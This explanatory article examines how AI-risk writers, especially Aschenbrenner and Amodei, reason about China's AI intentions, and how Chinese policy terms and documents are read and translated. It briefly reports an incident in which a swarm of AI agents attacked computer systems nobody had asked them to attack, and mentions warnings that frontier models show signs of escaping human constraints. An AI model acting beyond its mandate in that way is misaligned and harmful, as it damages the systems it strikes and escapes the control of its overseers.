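# The shortage of China expertise in AI risk and AI race analysis

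## The argument about slowing down and its premises about China

Researchers, forecasters, contributors to online forums and heads of AI companies have written about how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Many of their conclusions depend on the claim that China is racing to build superhuman AI, that it will not slow down, or that it ignores the danger. China specialists have objected that these writers often lack the language skills, sources or knowledge of Chinese institutions to support such claims.

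Claims about China matter most in the debate over whether American companies should slow down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears when he talks to people about AI safety: America must slow AI development before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not, so America cannot. Thompson has also often heard very intelligent people around the industry say "I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defend American strategy with a claim about China.

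The argument comes from a fear of existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its ability to shape its own future. One way this could happen is through loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The systems in question are usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which is far beyond that level. Definitions of AGI vary, and Thompson's working definition is a machine smarter than human experts across domains.

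The argument was made before the alarm of 2026. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, an essay against it, opens with a Microsoft executive who did not believe "for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because Americans had. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the argument more strongly in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that if companies in democratic countries all stopped or slowed, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and that he could not see how anyone would convince them to stop.

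By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps, the last of them coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He gave two reasons for the change, neither of which concerns China. AI models had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The old premise returned within days, when Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

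### Five claims inside one premise

The prediction that "China will not slow down" depends on at least five claims about what China's leaders want from AI, what its laboratories want, what those laboratories can build, how leaders and laboratories see the danger, and how they would respond if the United States held back. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that AI is now by far the technology China's leaders care most about, and that Xi Jinping values it as an aid to a huge number of industries. This is consistent with the AI+ initiative, a national policy of August 2025 for spreading AI through industry, science, services and government. In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of specialists, the economist Martin Chorzempa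 counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan for 2026 to 2030, up from six in the previous plan. The increase shows that the leadership takes AI seriously, but not whether it wants AGI, let alone wants it first. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle since 2017 in which the leadership's priorities shift between control and growth, depending on how it judges China's technological and economic position.

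The Chinese laboratories may have different aims. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting shows that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, is devoted to building AGI. Chorzempa, who calls himself an outlier on this point, thinks Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the forum author jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that these companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If that is right, a laboratory director could pursue AGI as fast as possible and see little reason to fear superintelligence.

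The technical capability of China's laboratories is a separate question. The Beijing company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese essay on AI's development and governance, reports that Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third firm, Zhipu, all publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that others can download and run the models. Yet Thompson finds China significantly behind in computing power and data-centre construction.

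Whether China can keep up in AI matters partly because, if it can't, the United States could slow down a little whatever Chinese leaders wanted. In January Amodei wanted to deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, so that democracies could use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

Over one weekend in September, officials in Beijing warned about AI while dismissing American calls to slow its development, Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. The warning came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who listed six major risks. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported that the first was a threat to political security, because hostile forces could use generative AI to fabricate rumours cheaply and in bulk. That is a real fear of AI, but it is quite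 different from the fear of losing control of a machine. An AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, describes policymakers who had focused mostly on deepfakes and child safety until the hacking ability of the newest models alarmed them.

There is little evidence of how China would respond to American restraint. China's foreign ministry called the appeal for pacing "fearmongering". In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Scott Singer attributes this to geopolitics and doubts that the stance is permanent. He thinks it may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models, but nobody has yet been able to test this forecast. The ministry was also responding to a particular offer from Amodei, who had presented pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing the American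 lead. The Chinese experts in Qi's article in the state-run *Global Times* saw both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. These reactions are weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a reciprocal limit with inspections. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but jacquesthibs found little further detail in China's short record of the meeting.

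The claim that America cannot slow down alone rests on the premise that a Chinese lead would be intolerable. That premise depends at least as much on the logic of rivalry as on facts about China. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, objects to the race framing because it obscures differences between the two countries' goals and strategies.

### What area studies adds

Area studies is research on one region, based on its language, history, institutions and original documents. A China specialist works from Chinese-language sources and has trained in, or long worked on, the country's politics, economy or technology.

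A case from November 2026 shows where that training is useful. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that AI could threaten human survival. A shorter piece on the journal's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), repeats the warning. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion".

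Some Chinese readers take the phrase *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, as jacquesthibs notes, which makes it a weaker echo of Western writing about runaway self-improvement. To interpret the article, a reader also has to know what kind of journal *Qiushi* is and how far an article there commits anyone in government. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, while other readers may take it as the journal's own view. A reader without this background would not know that specialists can disagree about such a text.

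### Who "China" is

China is a party-state, meaning that Communist Party bodies direct the state's ministries and agencies. The Politburo, roughly two dozen senior Party members under Xi Jinping, sets the overall direction. The State Council, the government's cabinet, is headed by the premier and runs the ministries. A 2018 restructuring shifted a good deal of authority from the State Council to the Party, according to CSIS, a Washington research institute.

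Several bodies below that level have a hand in AI:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, algorithms and generative AI. Under a second name it is also the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturing, electronics and telecoms.
- The National Development and Reform Commission is the planning ministry. It drafts the five-year plans and steers large investments.
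- The Ministry of Science and Technology organises state research.
- The Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin's ministry, runs intelligence and the secret police.

These bodies have different jobs, so a regulator of online speech will have different concerns from a ministry that wants factories to adopt AI. Local governments have their own interests too. Kendra Schaefer, writing in the DigiChina forum, describes how they raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often with little regard for demand or grid capacity, until central planners moved to take back control over where the centres go.

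DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and the much larger Alibaba are private companies. Charles Sun, in the same forum, argues that the state influences firms through financial incentives rather than by ordering them to build particular models or adopt particular chips. The Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products when agencies compare bids, and energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese-made AI processors. A firm that follows state priorities under these incentives may be doing what is cheapest, so its conduct is poor evidence of a government order.

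### Plans, opinions, measures, standards and commentaries

Claims about what "China has decided" usually go back to a document, and Chinese documents differ greatly in what they commit anyone to do.

| Document | Usual source | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | State Council; the legislature approves five-year plans | Sets aims and targets for years ahead | The 2017 AI plan |
| Opinion | State Council, Party offices, or both jointly | Gives officials principles and tasks | The August 2025 opinions on AI+ |
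| Binding measure | The CAC or a ministry, by formal order | Imposes duties on companies | The 2023 interim measures on generative AI |
| Technical standard | Official standards committees | Specifies tests and thresholds, as a requirement or a recommendation | Security requirements for generative AI services |
| Commentary | Newspapers and Party journals | Explains or argues for a position | The *Qiushi* article |

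*China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017) is DigiChina's English translation of the AI plan that China's State Council issued that year. The plan sets targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2030, it aims for China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. It also calls on officials to minimise risk and keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". The translators introduced the plan as aspirational.

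Johanna Costigan points out in the DigiChina forum that the current five-year plan encourages exploring "development pathways" toward general-purpose AI, a term some translators render as AGI, while the government's 2026 annual work report does not mention the subject. She infers from this difference that officials see general-purpose AI as worthwhile but not urgent.

The title of a Chinese legal text is a poor guide to its legal force, and the Law Library of Congress reports that many people who ask it for help with Chinese law have found the titles confusing. "Measures" and "provisions" may come from the State Council or from a ministry. The Law Library's *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014) recommends looking for the order that put the text into force. If the premier signed the order, the text is an administrative regulation, and if a minister signed it, the text is a departmental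 rule. A text with no such order is probably a "regulatory document", as most notices and opinions are. China Justice Observer's *What's Chinese Legal System?* (2020) places departmental rules on the lowest of four levels of law, so a measure from a single ministry ranks well below a statute but still binds the companies it covers.

The legal force of regulatory documents is harder to judge. The Law Library of Congress holds that they should not have the force of law, because China's Law on Legislation does not govern how agencies issue them. The legal scholar Jamie Horsley agrees that they fall outside that law but reports that they count as generally binding anyway. In *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*, Horsley cites a conservative estimate that they number in the millions and notes that people who contest an official action in court can ask the judges to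 review the document behind it. An analyst may therefore be as wrong to dismiss an official opinion as to read it as a statute. Standards are similarly ambiguous, since a recommended standard becomes hard to ignore once a regulator uses it to decide which services may launch.

Commentaries are not binding, but some are much closer to a decision than others. *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, relays a speech that Xi gave in Shanghai in July, including his call to take AI's risks seriously and keep it safe and controllable. Such a text is published to convey the leader's position. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"; Peng and Zeng, 2026) is a conversation in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* between a staff commentator and Zeng Yi, a scientist who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. Zeng's appearance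 there shows that editors find the subject fit to print, but it does not make his opinions policy.

### Three kinds of error

Mistakes about China in AI-risk writing come in three kinds, and each needs a different remedy. The first is mistranslation, which can be fixed by going back to the Chinese text. Some mistranslations are harmless. The first English version of the 2017 plan had "Next Generation" in its title, and according to a note to the DigiChina translation, the editor Graham Webster changed this to "New Generation" a year later. The change did not affect the substance. Other mistranslations can determine an argument's conclusion. If "general-purpose AI" is translated as "artificial general intelligence", a policy on useful software reads as a bid for superhuman machines.

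Anyone can get a fact wrong, including specialists. Jeffrey Ding, an academic who studies Chinese AI, made a mistake about American law, which his knowledge of Chinese could not prevent. He said on a podcast that the American export controls of October 2022 on advanced chips applied only to military users. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Race* carries a correction: the controls also require a licence to sell those chips to any user based in China.

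Wrong inferences from accurate facts are the hardest errors to catch, because every quotation and date checks out. Two examples show mistakes that better translation wouldn't prevent. China's foreign ministry dismissed the call to slow down, but it would be wrong to conclude that Chinese officials see no danger in AI, since the minister of state security had published his list of six dangers only days before. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and read *Qiushi*'s warning about human survival as an offer of restraint, though the article doesn't call for slowing development, as jacquesthibs points out.

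## What AI-risk writers have said about China, and what they knew

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of an OpenAI safety team, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay about the coming decade of AI. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), warned that he relied on a lot of speculation and projection but recommended the essay as a synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. Aalborg University in Denmark has since made the essay's chapter on China required reading, with questions about how far Denmark should align with American policy.

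Dario Amodei is the other writer whose claims about China have spread most widely. Two writers can't represent a field, but few others writing on AI risk have had an audience like theirs, so it matters what their claims are based on.

### Aschenbrenner's China chapter

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the China chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner begins by arguing that superintelligent machines doing military research could make a century of progress in less than a decade. By his account, a country that had superintelligence a year or two before its rivals would have something like the advantage that American-led forces had over Iraq in 1991, when they won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. He thinks the leading country could probably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

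National-security writers call this a decisive strategic advantage. Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie specialist on Chinese AI policy, told Thompson that people who work on nuclear security have a very hard time accepting the claim. The claim is not about China, so any expertise Aschenbrenner lacked at this step was in submarines and missile defence.

Aschenbrenner treated China as the competitor and argued that it could take the lead by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. Chinese factories could already make chips at 7 nanometres, the manufacturing generation of Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B was two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar. He did not expect the extra cost to stop China. Processors account for only 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre, and manufacturing the logic chip accounts for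 less than 5 per cent of what Nvidia charges for a processor, so tripling the manufacturing cost would come nowhere near tripling the total. He thought electricity would be the tighter limit, and that China had the advantage there because it had added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

He expected Western laboratories to be well ahead on algorithms, an advantage that might be equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he also expected them to lose this lead. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the chapter on security, he predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) within 12 to 24 months.

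Aschenbrenner offers much less on what the Party wants. He wrote in the security chapter that it "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", slang for being convinced that AGI is close and will matter enormously. He expected this to change once AI began to automate software engineering and company valuations reached the trillions, because he expected the same events to make Washington take AGI seriously. He therefore based his forecast for Beijing on his forecast for Washington, assuming that great powers react alike. That may well be true, but someone who studies how the Politburo takes up new technologies could test it.

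Aschenbrenner writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP," then lists things the Party has done or said it will do, including the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, mass surveillance and the threats against Taiwan. He grants that even with superintelligence the Party might leave other countries alone. But he would not rely on that, so he wants the democracies to hold a lead of perhaps two years, part of which they could spend on making the technology safe. He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain too much by secretly breaking it. Under his plan, China would get an offer only once it was clear that America would win. It would receive non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

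The chapter has 14 notes. Nine concern Chinese models, Chinese chips or the theft of secrets, and five concern forms of government, arms control, the size of the lead and the danger of war. In the only note that mentions a Chinese leader, Aschenbrenner remarks that worry about China's dependence on American open-source models seems to have reached the premier. English-language readers could already have learned this in March 2024 from *China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned* (Mendoza, 2024), which summarised a *South China Morning Post* report that researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had told Premier Li Qiang of "a serious lack of self-sufficiency".

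In the two chapters, Aschenbrenner quotes no Chinese-language document and names no China specialist. The people he does name include Winston Churchill, the investor Marc Andreessen and Daniel Ellsberg, who once helped plan American nuclear war. To illustrate what intelligence agencies can do, he recommends a book by a defector from Soviet military intelligence. Of the 48 links in *Lock Down the Labs*, 29 go to eight sites, all in English: his own essay, Wikipedia, the US Justice Department, the *New York Times*, the research institute RAND, two technology news sites and Freedom House. The linked pages might still contain more China expertise than his text shows.

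The chapter still has some value as an account of Chinese capability. Its chip and electricity figures are specific enough to check, and a semiconductor analyst who doesn't read Chinese could check most of them. But the conclusion depends just as much on how China would act, and very little of the research addressed that.

### Amodei's essays

Amodei's claims about China are shorter and spread over several texts. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that China was "several years behind" the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity. He thought the critical period for building very powerful AI would probably fall within those years, so he saw no reason to give China's industry "a giant boost" by selling it chips. This argument depends on his estimates of the chip gap and of when powerful AI will arrive, but not on any view of what Xi Jinping wants. If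 powerful AI takes fifteen years to arrive, a delay of several years in chips matters little, and if Chinese factories catch up sooner than he thought, the gap may close before the critical period ends.

In May his company, Anthropic, made the political claim at greater length in *2028* (2026), which describes two scenarios for global leadership in AI. The paper argues that America and its allies must stay ahead of governments like the CCP, because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power among nations.

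Amodei's September essay, which called for a slowdown, kept this view of China but expressed it in sharper language. He wrote that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter to *The Straits Times*, picks out "grave danger" and "militarily existential" from the words he used for China or a Chinese lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese firms' remote use of data centres abroad. A few days later, he told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

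By November his wording had changed slightly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still holds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The September summary of his third step referred to coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible, but he now describes that step as coordinating with China on AI safety without loosening export controls. He also praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The change came after a summit between Trump and Xi, so it may reflect new diplomacy more than a new understanding of China.

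In the opening of his September essay, Amodei supports his two reasons for slowing down with links to Anthropic's and OpenAI's own accounts of AI that helps to build its successors, and to an outside investigation of the swarm incident. Those sources are evidence about AI, while his statements about China there are premises, which rest mostly on the expectation that China will behave as authoritarian powers do. Nobody has published a count of the Chinese-language sources or China specialists behind his essays, and a fair one would be hard to make, because a chief executive's links don't show whom the policy staff consulted.

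In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a small advantage in one model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. These are fair questions, but only some of them are about China. Another critic complained that Amodei never discusses the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps look aggressive to the other. That criticism is about international relations theory and would apply whichever country Amodei had in mind.

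The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that an editorial in the state-backed *Global Times* called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI. Ten days later the letter-writer argued that it is unrealistic to expect a government to negotiate after such labels, and cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The study was about the public, as the letter-writer concedes, and leaders may be less easily put off.

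The same weekend, on 13 September, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu gave a less official view in a Chinese-language blog post that went viral in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI models run efficiently on chips, and expects AI to write them as well as he does within a year. He keeps working because he thinks other firms' models would end his career even if he stopped or sabotaged his own company's training runs. He therefore feels he has no choice but to join what he calls a cruel arms race.

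Liu, an engineer in China, makes the same race argument, but the rivals he has in mind are companies. His post gives Amodei some support, because it shows that a capable person at a leading Chinese laboratory intends to keep going. But he also writes that he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and believes that everyone should have it, openly and cheaply. An appeal to slow down from the head of Anthropic was unlikely to persuade him, whatever its merits. One blog post can't represent a laboratory, let alone a country, but this one gives details about motives that are missing from both Aschenbrenner's chapter and the opening of Amodei's essay.

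A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised the possibility that "China will not stop" is true only for now. Under *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei's January essay, the commenter asked whether Amodei simply had yet to obtain the evidence that would make China stop, and how he might find it. The commenter had in mind the AI 2027 scenario, a detailed forecast in which clear proof that an AI system has turned against its makers appears only once a fairly advanced system exists. On that view, Chinese leaders' willingness to stop is not fixed, and an expert could not look it up today.

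### Criticism from inside the community

Some of the earliest complaints about the shortage of China expertise came from people in effective altruism, the movement from which much of AI-risk research grew, before China specialists objected. Most of these early critics said that they weren't China experts either.

In *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* (2024), Ben Millwood worried that Aschenbrenner's picture of a China bent on global dystopia came from "crudely analogising the CCP to the USSR", or perhaps to American expansionism, rather than from informed analysis of how China thinks about AI or what it wants in the long run. His impression was that Chinese leaders care mainly about their national security and about what they regard as the Chinese people and Chinese territory. He thought that, beyond Taiwan and similar claims, they would seek global dominance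 only as far as necessary to stop other expansionist powers from threatening them. If so, China might be less keen to race and more open to the argument that AGI is dangerous.

Millwood admitted this was superficial. He had so far read only summaries of Aschenbrenner's text, and he said any article he wrote would amount to "an appeal to listen to experts in the field".

Millwood's complaint is half right. The chapters do lack any analysis of how China thinks about AI, but Aschenbrenner does not argue that China is like the Soviet Union. He mentions the Soviet Union in a note on arms control and as the home of the defector whose book he recommends, and his listed reasons to fear the Party are things the Party itself did or said. He does borrow his picture of the contest from the Cold War, with two blocs, a decisive weapon and a non-proliferation deal on the winner's terms.

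One person replied to Millwood by recommending the China sections of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argues that an AI catastrophe is especially likely to start in China. This person did not feel expert enough to endorse the report but had become more hawkish after reading it, so reading more about China does not reliably make people less worried about it. Another said that anyone who doesn't understand the Chinese situation should avoid loud, confident predictions that a race is the only way. A third disagreed, saying that people who see no alternative to a race should say so openly, because others can't argue with hidden beliefs and suspicion about them feeds the race. The second person conceded that restraint was not a good general rule.

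One person who had spent a decade in China wrote that they had lost count of the confident but inaccurate things people say about the country, some of them in best-selling books. They thought that showing what is wrong with such accounts takes at least the equivalent of an undergraduate degree in Chinese studies, plus many hours of work on each. Another reply said that national policy-making in China is opaque to nearly everyone outside the top of the government, whatever their training.

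In its August 2023 newsletter, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, wrote that China had made several efforts to keep its access to chips, including smuggling, buying chips just under the legal limit and investing in its own industry. A technical AI safety researcher wrote in to ask who "China" was. Smugglers, private firms and ministries had each done some of these things for their own reasons, and describing them as a single actor makes an arms race between two governments sound like a fact.

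A reply to this researcher agreed, and added that forum readers know how much quarrelling lies behind a policy of "the US" but forget it when the subject is "China". The reply also corrected the researcher's overstatement that nations were plainly not meaningful players in AI development. It pointed to export controls, subsidies and governments' role in creating the chip industry, including providing half the start-up money for the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. An account of Chinese AI would be wrong if it left out the state or covered nothing else.

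Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology who has taught online for a Chinese university, has made the broadest version of the criticism in dozens of forum comments. He thinks effective altruists apply models from Western liberal democracies to countries where they don't fit. He disputes the common claim that China would rush ahead if America slowed, because he doesn't think Beijing is generally expansionist, as Japan was in the 1930s, except toward Taiwan. He concluded from his classes that people in China speak more freely than Westerners suppose, except on a short list of forbidden topics, and that they could certainly discuss the dangers of AI.

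Miller, too, says he is not a China expert, and some of his statements are as sweeping as those he criticises. He is sure, for instance, that China will take Taiwan sooner or later. One of his guesses has held up well. He feared that if people talked about alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) as a solvable problem, China might assume that clever Americans were handling it and that their solutions could be copied later. In September 2026 the economist Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can piggyback on American work on alignment and security.

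### The case for writing about China without training

The best defence of Aschenbrenner is that he was planning for a bad case rather than predicting one. He wrote only that America should "operate under the assumption" of an all-out Chinese effort. If a Chinese lead would be disastrous and nobody outside the leadership can read its intentions, a cautious planner might look at capability and past conduct instead of guessing at intentions. Reading Chinese-language documents would not have changed the facts about either, such as the number of power stations or the camps in Xinjiang. The reply about opaque policy-making also supports him, since the experts he did not consult can't see into the Politburo either.

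This defence covers some of his recommendations better than others. He wanted AI companies to protect their secrets, and some of his reasons, such as the threat from North Korea, Russia, Iran and criminal hackers, had nothing to do with Beijing's plans. A reader could reject everything he wrote about the Party and still agree with that recommendation.

The comparison with insurance works less well for Aschenbrenner's treatment of diplomacy. Insurance costs little relative to the house, but a race through the most dangerous stage of AI development is one of the disasters he fears. He writes that a neck-and-neck contest would leave no margin for safety. Wrongly assuming an all-out Chinese effort would therefore do great harm, and a planner who has to weigh that harm needs some estimate of how likely the effort is. Aschenbrenner gives none beyond the analogy with Washington. He argues from incentives,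 rather than from facts about China, that any treaty would be too tempting to break. But this assumes that Chinese leaders would value winning the race as he does and would think the technology safe enough to seize.

Amodei has a stronger claim to a similar defence, because he states a technical premise that readers can check (the chip gap) and draws a limited conclusion from it (don't sell chips). He also changed his mind about pacing when the evidence about AI changed. The claim that nobody could persuade Beijing to stop is harder to defend this way, because it is a prediction about how particular officials would respond to evidence and offers. The reason he gave for it in January was that he could not see how such persuasion could happen.

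### How scarce the expertise is

No published survey shows how many people who work on AI risk read Chinese, have lived in China or have studied its politics, so anyone who says the field has almost no China specialists, or enough of them, is relying on impressions.

The impressions all suggest a shortage. In 2018, 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people who want careers working on such risks, was already urging readers to become China specialists, which it had little reason to do if there were plenty. Thompson keeps meeting people in the AI industry who say they aren't experts on China and then build a strategy around it anyway. In the short exchange under Millwood's post, he and two people who replied said they were not experts, and only one person mentioned long experience of the country. This counts against the forum but also in its favour, since people who know they lack expertise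 can ask for help.

Consulting China experts turned out to be quite easy. Thompson, who has never claimed to know China, spent two weeks calling and emailing and found a dozen experts on China and AI who would answer his questions and send him primary sources. Before Millwood wrote his post, someone had pointed him to existing work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and by Brian Tse, a specialist on AI governance in China. Many engineers at American AI companies grew up in China and read Chinese natively, though that does not mean they have studied Party institutions. Part of the apparent shortage is therefore a failure to consult, which an author can fix in two weeks.

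The supply of new specialists is a slower problem. The Institute of International Education counted about 11,600 Americans studying in China in the 2018–19 academic year. China's pandemic border closures cut the number to 211 in 2021–22, and it was still below 500 a year later. It has risen since, but the missing years matter because someone who would have gone to Beijing at twenty in 2021 would be starting a career as an analyst about now.

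Enrolment in Chinese courses at American colleges began to fall well before the pandemic. The Modern Language Association counted about 61,000 students of Chinese in 2013 and fewer in both its 2016 and 2021 censuses. The federal government has also withdrawn some of its support. President Trump ended the Fulbright exchange programme with mainland China and Hong Kong by executive order in July 2020, and in September 2025 the Department of Education halted that year's grants for university area-studies centres and their language fellowships.

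Trained specialists have also lost access to material. In 2023 CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic work, cut foreign universities off from parts of its collection, including dissertations and statistical yearbooks. Analysts outside China now depend more on documents the authorities choose to publish, on company papers, and on posts like Liu's, which they have to find and save before a censor removes them. Liu broke off a remark about communism mid-paragraph, saying he was worried the rest wouldn't get through.

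## Chinese terms with more than one English meaning

Publicly available Chinese documents may still support opposite conclusions in English, depending on how their terms are translated. Chinese writers use *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) for both AGI and general-purpose AI, which English speakers can distinguish. General-purpose AI is useful for many tasks but may fall far short of people at most of them. In the Chinese term, *tongyong* means "general" or "for common use", and *rengong zhineng* is the ordinary term for artificial intelligence.

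Arguments about whether the Chinese state has set out to build AGI often come back to three official texts that contain the term.

| Text | Chinese wording | If it means general-purpose AI | If it means AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 AI plan | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | Researchers should study the mathematics of AI that works across many tasks | The State Council made the theory of human-level AI a research topic in 2017 |
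| Politburo readout, April 2023 | 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险 | The leadership had noticed ChatGPT, wanted China to develop such systems and saw risks in them | The leadership endorsed the development of human-level machines and feared their dangers |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | Officials and companies should work out how to develop broadly useful models | The state is looking for a route to human-level AI |

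### One phrase in the 2017 AI plan

The Chinese term for AGI (通用人工智能) appears only once in the 2017 plan, in a box of research topics. It is in the last item under "big data intelligence theory", after topics such as decision-making with incomplete information. DigiChina's translators rendered the item as "data-driven common AI data models and theories", so readers who relied on their version would not have found AGI there. They also wrote "data models" where the Chinese has "mathematical models" (数学模型), which makes the item even easier to overlook.

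Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese industrial policy, uses "AGI" to translate the phrase in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), but he argues that one passing mention shows how little attention Beijing paid to the idea. By contrast, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, cited the phrase in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), together with a line about AI with "strong generalization capabilities", as evidence that general intelligence was a core research target from the start. The article later claims that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the Chinese term, but its own quotation contradicts this.

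Other passages in the plan somewhat support the general-purpose reading, since they use *tongyong* for general-purpose chips, common software and technical standards that military and civilian users would share. This isn't conclusive, because a compound can have a technical meaning that its parts lack, and researchers already used this compound for AGI.

The plan's most ambitious line about machine intelligence calls for "hybrid enhanced intelligence" whose learning and thinking approach or exceed the human level (接近或超过人类智能水平). These systems combine people with machines, and the research topics listed for them include keeping a human in the loop. Quoted without that context, the line sounds like a plan for superhuman machines. It doesn't contain the disputed Chinese term for AGI, so someone who searches the plan only for that term will miss it.

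Even if the phrase in the box means AGI, the State Council asked for mathematical theory. It set no date for it and did not tell anyone to build such a system.

### The Politburo's sentence and its explanation

In the official summary, or readout, of its 28 April 2023 meeting on the economy, the Politburo called for China to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, create an environment for innovation and guard against risks. It was the first Politburo readout to promote the technology, according to *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post by Fynn Heide for the research organisation GovAI.

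Chinese state media published three English translations of the same term, so an analyst who quotes one as the official English is choosing among them. On the day of the meeting, CGTN's *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023) used "general artificial intelligence", while Global Times' *Key meeting affirms China's better-than-expected economic recovery, identifies weak links* (2023) used "universal artificial intelligence" and left out the warning about its risks. By the next day, an English report on a China Daily (2023) site used "artificial general intelligence", as did *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), which appeared there the following week.

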